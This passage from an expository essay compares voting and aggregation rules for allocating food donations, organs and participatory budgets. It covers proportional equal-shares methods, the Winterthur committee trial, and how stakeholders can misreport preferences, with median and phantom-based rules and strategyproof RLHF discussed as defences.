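The rules considered so far pick the best option each time, which can be unfair over a series of decisions. Suppose six of ten stakeholders always want deliveries to go to the east of a city and the other four always want them to go to the west. Majority voting sends every delivery east, and so does adding up utilities if everyone cares equally, so even after a hundred deliveries the four have had no influence. Including each charity's waiting time in the models, as the food project did, helps only if people give it some weight.

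Proportional rules give each group influence in line with its size. One of them, the method of equal shares, divides the budget equally among the participants and lets them jointly buy what they support. Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, give the standard definition. A project is affordable at price q if

cost = min(q × u₁, b₁) + min(q × u₂, b₂) + …

where uᵢ is person i's utility for the project and bᵢ is what remains of their share. Everyone pays the same price per unit of utility, but nobody pays more than they have left. The rule repeatedly buys the project with the lowest price, charges its supporters, and stops when they can't afford anything else.

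Suppose the ten stakeholders have $1,000, or $100 each, and there are five possible projects on each side of the city, costing $200 each. Everyone has a utility of 1 for each project on their preferred side and 0 for the others. An eastern project costs each of its six supporters $33.33, while a western one costs each of its four supporters $50, so the rule selects eastern projects first. After three of them, the six supporters have spent all their money, and the other four stakeholders have enough for two western projects. Funding the projects with the most votes would instead select all five eastern projects and no western ones.

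If the western projects cost $300 each, the four supporters could buy only one. Each would have $25 left, so $100 of the budget would go unspent. In practice, organisers add a step to spend the remainder.

### The Winterthur trial

A foundation in Winterthur, Switzerland, invites residents drawn by lot from the city's population register to join a committee that distributes about 400,000 Swiss francs a year to cultural projects. In 2025 the committee had 38 members and considered 121 proposals. It used Komitee Equal Shares, a modified form of equal shares that Yang helped design.

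The members first agreed on eight aims, such as helping newcomers and reaching many people, and voted on how much each should count. They also chose how to split the budget between individual votes and group judgments. Their proposals for the groups' share ranged from 20% to 80% and averaged 49.5%, so they settled on half. On decision day, small groups discussed how well projects served each aim and awarded points. Each member then had 20 points to give to their favourites. The program gave every member an equal virtual budget and every aim a budget in proportion to its importance.

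The committee funded 43 projects for a total of 378,901 francs. Yang and Scheurer compare this with a simpler "greedy" rule, which funds the projects with the most points until the money runs out.

| Method | Projects funded | Average grant (francs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy, individual votes only | 35 | 10,855 |
| Greedy, group points only | 33 | 11,476 |
| Komitee Equal Shares, both | 43 | 8,812 |

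A project's cost had no detectable effect on whether members gave it points. A rule that ignores cost would therefore tend to spend the budget on fewer, more expensive projects, and the method of equal shares counteracts this. However, the comparison changes both the rule and the inputs, because each greedy version used only half of the committee's judgments. Running the greedy rule on the combined points would have isolated the rule's effect.

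Yang and Scheurer also report that the funded projects served the committee's aims better, scoring 86.0 compared with 71.0 and 68.5. That is about two points per project under every method, so the higher score mostly reflects the larger number of projects.

The program also produced receipts showing which members and aims had paid for each project. This is an advantage over a Borda score because members can see where their share of the money went. But the committee saw the results at the end of a long day, and several members said they had not understood the method. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or rather satisfied with their opportunities to take part in the selection.

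Proportional rules are fair to the people whose values the system follows, but not necessarily to recipients. Suppose 40% of stakeholders would refuse livers to former drinkers. A proportional rule would let that group decide who gets about 40% of the livers. Two former drinkers with the same medical need could then get different decisions because livers became available for them in different weeks. Pantries can take turns because food arrives every week, but a patient may not live until the next turn. For organs, one compromise rule for everyone seems better.

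### How often do the rules disagree on real data?

The freezer example exaggerates the problem, because its three factions disagree sharply and use very different numbers. The food project's stakeholders largely agreed, so the choice of rule probably matters much less there. Baharav and colleagues compared rules on the project's data but did not count how many donations would have gone to a different charity under a different rule.

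The largest comparison on real ballots comes from participatory budgeting. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, collected data from 617 elections in the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. The table gives their results for the 225 elections in which at least 1,000 residents ticked the projects they approved of. "Total" is residents' combined satisfaction as a share of the maximum possible. The fairness score covers groups that agree on some projects and whose share of the budget could pay for them. It compares what each group's worst-served member got with what those projects would have given that person, and 1 is the best possible score.

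| Rule | Total, by money spent | Fairness, by money spent | Total, by number of projects | Fairness, by number of projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise the total | 100% | 0.54 | 100% | 0.93 |
| Greedy | 97% | 0.69 | 98% | 0.97 |
| Equal shares, leftovers spent | 80% | 0.93 | 98% | 0.96 |

If a resident's satisfaction depends on how much money goes to projects they approved, equal shares is much fairer than the greedy rule but gives up 17 percentage points of the total. If satisfaction depends on how many of their approved projects are funded, the two rules score almost the same. A city therefore has to decide what counts as a benefit to a resident before it can tell whether its voting rule matters. Even then, two rules with similar overall satisfaction scores can fund different projects.

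There is little evidence from allocation systems themselves. None of these studies applied several rules to the same stakeholders' answers and counted how many recipients changed. The closest result may be Freedman and colleagues' kidney simulation, in which the sizes of the fitted scores hardly mattered. But it used a single pooled model, so it didn't compare ways of combining people's answers.

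The food-donation project has most of what a proper test needs, including models of its stakeholders and records of 1,760 donations. Researchers could rerun the allocations using addition with each kind of rescaling, the Borda count, majority comparisons, the product, the worst-off rule and a proportional rule. They would have to update every charity's donation history separately under each rule, because the models take past donations into account. They could then count how many donations go to a different charity when the rule changes.

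That count needs a benchmark because the models' estimates are uncertain. The researchers could keep the rule fixed, refit the models to random samples of each person's answers, and count the changes again. If switching rules changed the recipient of 5% of the donations and refitting changed 20%, the charity should collect better answers before it debates rules. If the figures were reversed, stakeholders should have a say in the rule.

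For food, the researchers should also compare each charity's total over a year, because changing the rule could redirect individual deliveries without changing how much each charity receives overall. Organ allocations don't even out in this way, so the researchers should count every patient who gets an organ under one rule but not under another.

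## Whether interested parties can gain by misreporting

If stakeholders did not answer honestly, rerunning old donations under several rules would not show how much the rule matters. Someone who knows how the charity combines the answers may get a result they prefer by answering falsely. In the freezer example, pantry B won the Borda count with 11 points to A's 10 and C's 6. All five of A's supporters rank the pantries A, B, C. If one of them submits A, C, B instead, B loses a point and ties with A. If two do, A wins.

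The trick can also backfire. If all five do it, the scores are 10 for A, 6 for B and 11 for C, so the freezer goes to the pantry they like least. C's supporters could respond by ranking B first, since they prefer B to A. To gain by lying, people need some idea of what others will submit, and often an agreement about who will lie.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that changing the voting rule can't remove the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when

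- people submit rankings, and any ranking is allowed,
- the rule picks one winner without using chance, and
- at least three options can win.

Under these conditions, either the rule has a dictator or somebody can gain in some situations by submitting a false ranking. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens. Gibbard also proved a more general result covering scores and other kinds of ballot. If there are at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, a person's best ballot can depend on what they expect others to do.

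The consultation methods described earlier have the same weakness. An and Du point out that people who supply comparisons for a pooled model can have a reason to misreport, because the model is in effect a Borda count. Sasaki (2023), in *Strategic manipulation in group decisions with pairwise comparisons*, analysed the analytic hierarchy process as a game and found that only in very limited situations was honesty a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do.

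### Do the heart survey's answers follow interests?

Anagnostides and colleagues argue that misreporting matters for organ allocation. They say small rural transplant centres gain when hearts travel widely, while urban centres gain from local priority, so staff at either may answer a consultation in their own centre's interest. Patients and their families could likewise exaggerate the importance of whatever would move them up the queue. They cite as an example a national survey on heart allocation that gave "prior living donor" status a weight of 13.9%. They think this weight should be zero for a fixed pool of patients, though they accept that a positive weight might encourage people to donate.

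The paper's data on strategic behaviour cover what hospitals and procurement organisations do. For example, out-of-sequence allocations fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026, after federal officials began to scrutinise them. Heart transplants also rise slightly each May, just after a reporting deadline for the centres' performance ratings, although the researchers say they can't rule out other causes. The paper doesn't measure whether anyone misreports their values in a consultation.

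The survey's own results give little support to the suspicion about donors. According to minutes from OPTN (2024), 702 people took part, and the 13 participating members of the Heart Committee gave prior donors 13.7%, almost the same as everyone else. Messick (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*, breaks the weights down by group:

| Group | Participants | Prior living donor | Very nearby candidate |
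| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients and caregivers | 138 | 13.8% | 3.6% |
| General public | 66 | 14.9% | 3.0% |
| Transplant hospital professionals | 396 | 13.8% | 2.9% |
| Procurement professionals | 90 | 14.2% | 2.8% |
| Laboratory professionals | 12 | 13.7% | 3.6% |

If patients had inflated the donor weight to help themselves, theirs should be higher than other groups', but it equals the hospital professionals' and is lower than the general public's. These figures also don't support the Heart Committee's explanation that the weight was unexpectedly high because of the number of patients and caregivers who responded. Gratitude towards donors is a simpler explanation. Few people waiting for a heart have donated an organ, so few would gain from a higher weight.

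The table can't be used to test the claim about rural and urban centres because it groups all hospital professionals together, so opposite exaggerations by the two kinds of centre could cancel out in the 2.9%. It is also uncertain which kind of centre would benefit from a higher weight on proximity. In the public comments on OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024), one participant objected to the low weight on proximity because their centre was hard to reach and had to turn down organs. Others worried that small centres couldn't afford the machines that keep a heart usable on a long journey.

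Those comments follow people's roles more closely than the survey weights do. A member of the network's procurement committee wanted more weight on proximity, although procurement professionals had given it the least weight of any group in the survey. The Living Donor Committee strongly supported priority for donors. But procurement staff also know better than most people how hard it is to find a plane at night, so their position may reflect knowledge as much as self-interest.

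### Why the median resists exaggeration

Suppose five people report weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 for proximity, and the agency uses the mean, 0.20. If one of the people at 0.3 reports 1.0 instead, the mean rises to 0.34, which is higher than this person wants but closer to 0.3 than the original mean was. Reporting 0.8 would produce exactly 0.30. The two people at 0.1 could then retaliate by reporting 0, which would lower the mean to 0.26.

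The median is 0.2 throughout. It depends on how many reports lie on each side of it, but not on how far away they are. Someone who wants a higher weight is already counted above the median, so reporting an even higher one changes nothing. Reporting one below 0.2 could only lower the result. The person at 0.2 already has the weight they want. As long as everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal, nobody can gain by lying about a single weight.

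An interest group can still gain by recruiting participants. If two more people who want 0.3 join the panel, the median becomes 0.3. A sincere report of 1.0 also has the same effect on the median as a report of 0.3, so a patient with an unusually strong claim cannot move the result any more than someone who exaggerates can.

### Weights that have to add up to one

When the median is taken separately for each weight in an allocation score, the medians may not add up to 1. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) gives an example with three people and three projects, in which each person splits the budget equally between a different pair of projects. Every project then has a median share of one half, so the medians add up to 1.5 times the budget.

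Rescaling the medians, the obvious repair, again lets parties gain by lying. The table applies another of their examples to allocation weights, in percent.

| | Proximity | Waiting time | Urgency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Person 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| Person 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Person 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Separate medians | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Rescaled medians | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |

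If person 1 reports 35, 35 and 30 instead, the medians become 10, 10 and 30. Rescaling these gives 20, 20 and 60, exactly what person 1 wanted. By understating the importance of urgency, person 1 stops the rescaling from inflating it.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, found a way to make the medians add up to 100% without creating this opportunity to gain by misreporting. For each weight, a program adds artificial reports, called phantoms, to the real ones. The phantoms all start at 0, and because there is one more phantom than there are people, every median is 0 too. The program then raises the phantoms, which raises the medians, and stops when the medians add up to 100%.

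In the version called independent markets, the phantoms stay equally spaced as they rise, until they reach the maximum (*Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) gives a compact definition). With these five people, the phantoms stop at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The reports and phantoms for urgency are then 0, 20, 20, 25, 40, 60, 60, 80, 82, 85 and 100, with a median of 60. The other two medians are both 20, so person 1 gets the same result by reporting honestly.

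Person 4, who wants much more weight on proximity, might report 100, 0 and 0. This would change nothing under independent markets, but under the mean it would raise proximity from 23 to 29 and also bring the other two weights closer to person 4's ideal. Freeman and colleagues prove that under any rule of the same type as independent markets, a lie that moves one weight towards a person's ideal moves the others away by at least as much in total.

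The proof assumes that people judge a result by adding up the differences between its weights and their ideal ones. A hospital that cares only about how many hearts it receives might judge results differently, in which case the guarantee wouldn't cover that hospital.

The rules also differ in how they treat minorities. Suppose 100 people want all the weight on urgency and 99 want it all on waiting time. The rule that minimises people's total distance from the result puts all the weight on urgency, while the independent markets rule splits it almost equally. Freeman and colleagues prove that no rule of this type can both split the weight proportionally in such cases and always avoid results that could be improved for one person without making anyone else worse off. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) shows that other truthful rules exist, and some of them may avoid this conflict.

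### Do people become honest when lying doesn't pay?

Puppe and Rollmann tested the mean and the rescaled median in a laboratory with 120 participants, mostly students. Groups of five divided 100 units among three projects, and each participant earned more money the closer the result was to an ideal split the researchers had assigned them.

Only 6% of votes were honest under the mean, compared with 19% under the rescaled median. Participants quickly learned to exaggerate under the mean. Excluding one role in which honesty was the expected strategy, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth when participants didn't know each other's ideals. Under the rescaled median, none of the participants who could have used person 1's trick, or a similar one, found it. Participants also earned more under the median.

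The low figure for the median is concerning because honesty was among the best choices for most participants. About 60% of votes were best responses if everyone else was honest, but many of those votes were false. People lose nothing by lying when the lie can't change the result. A median can therefore remove most of the gain from lying without giving an agency an accurate record of what people value. The experiment probably overstates the problem for organ consultations, though, since people may be more reluctant to misstate their moral views than a split assigned to them in a game.

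People also have to understand the more complicated rules. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee against manipulation may be worthless in practice if people don't understand it and try to game the system anyway. A public body could explain a median in one sentence, but would need longer to explain moving phantoms.

### What honesty costs when a program learns the weights

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extends these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train an AI system on people's comparisons of its outputs. It shows that existing methods are not strategy-proof, meaning that people can gain by misreporting. In the worst case, one person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

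Removing every incentive to misreport severely limits the welfare a method can guarantee. With k people, no strategy-proof method can provably guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare, which is a fifth for five people. The reason is close to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Such a method has to follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options, and either can be terrible for everyone else.

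The proposed alternative fits weights to each person's answers, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. People can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on that gain roughly halves when they answer four times as many questions. The loss of welfare also shrinks as more people take part, provided each gives enough answers.

These guarantees hold only if the system can adjust each feature's average independently. Organ allocation doesn't meet this condition, because a policy that gains more life years may have to send hearts further. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes a similar compromise, in which groups have no reason to lie about their first choice and can gain only a limited amount from other lies.

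Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by using each person's fitted weights to cast a vote on one two-option decision at a time. Only the option each person favours counts, so multiplying one's weights by ten has no effect. Picking a person at random and following their preference also leaves no one able to gain by misreporting. But if a few people care very strongly about something that most people slightly oppose, as with the housebound clients earlier, the random method can lose nearly all of the achievable welfare.

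On the real kidney and food-donation data, the method lost only a limited fraction, because participants mostly favoured the same options and differed in how strongly they felt. This is encouraging, but a heart usually has many possible recipients, and votes on pairs of patients can produce a cycle, so the method doesn't yet provide a complete queue.

### When one voice among many is enough

One person in a large survey arguably has too little influence to bother lying. In the heart survey, a respondent could give proximity the most weight by rating it nine times as important as each of the other six attributes and rating those six as equal. Proximity would then get a weight of 9/15, or 60%. These answers are consistent, so the usual check would not flag them. If the network averages everyone's weights, one such person among 702 raises the weight on proximity by about 0.08 percentage points.

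But 70 people who agreed to answer this way would raise it from 3.0% to about 8.7%. Professional associations and hospitals can easily reach that many people. Using the median would help, because 70 extreme answers move the median no more than 70 answers slightly above it.

Small panels are vulnerable to misreporting even when their members don't coordinate. In the food project, each of the three staff members had about 15% of the vote. The organ committees that recommend the final weights have perhaps one or two dozen members, many of whom work at transplant centres.

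Giving each group a fixed share of the vote can let a few people in a small group shift the result of a large survey. The heart survey's published "adjusted" weights match the unweighted average of the five groups' figures, so each of the 12 laboratory professionals counted for as much as 33 hospital professionals. If all 12 had given proximity 60%, its adjusted weight would have risen from 3.2% to about 14.5%. The same answers from 12 hospital professionals would have added about 0.3 percentage points. Using the median within each group wouldn't prevent this if everyone in the smallest group gave the same answer.

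Participants can also influence the result before anyone reports a weight, and no rule for combining weights can correct for that. For example, Anagnostides and colleagues expect transplant centres to argue for measuring survival at one year or at five, depending on which makes their own results look better.

### Evidence that would reveal misreporting

To test whether people misreport, researchers need to change the incentive to lie while keeping people's values and knowledge the same. If urban surgeons put more weight on proximity than rural ones, that alone would not show misreporting, since the two groups may sincerely disagree or have seen different problems.

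The network could test for strategic exaggeration without deceiving anyone. At the next consultation, it could randomly assign participants to two panels, take the mean of one panel's answers and the median of the other's, and tell each panel in advance which it will use. If participants exaggerate strategically, the panel told about the mean should give more extreme answers. The laboratory results suggest that some people would misreport under the median too, so the difference between the panels would underestimate misreporting.

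A second test could compare answers about different organs. Researchers would first simulate which hospitals gain from wider sharing of hearts. They would then ask heart surgeons how much distance should count for hearts and for an organ their hospital doesn't transplant, describing the medical harm from travel as the same for both. A surgeon who favours local priority for both organs probably believes in it. If surgeons favoured it only for hearts, and mainly at hospitals that stood to gain from it, their answers would be hard to explain without self-interest.
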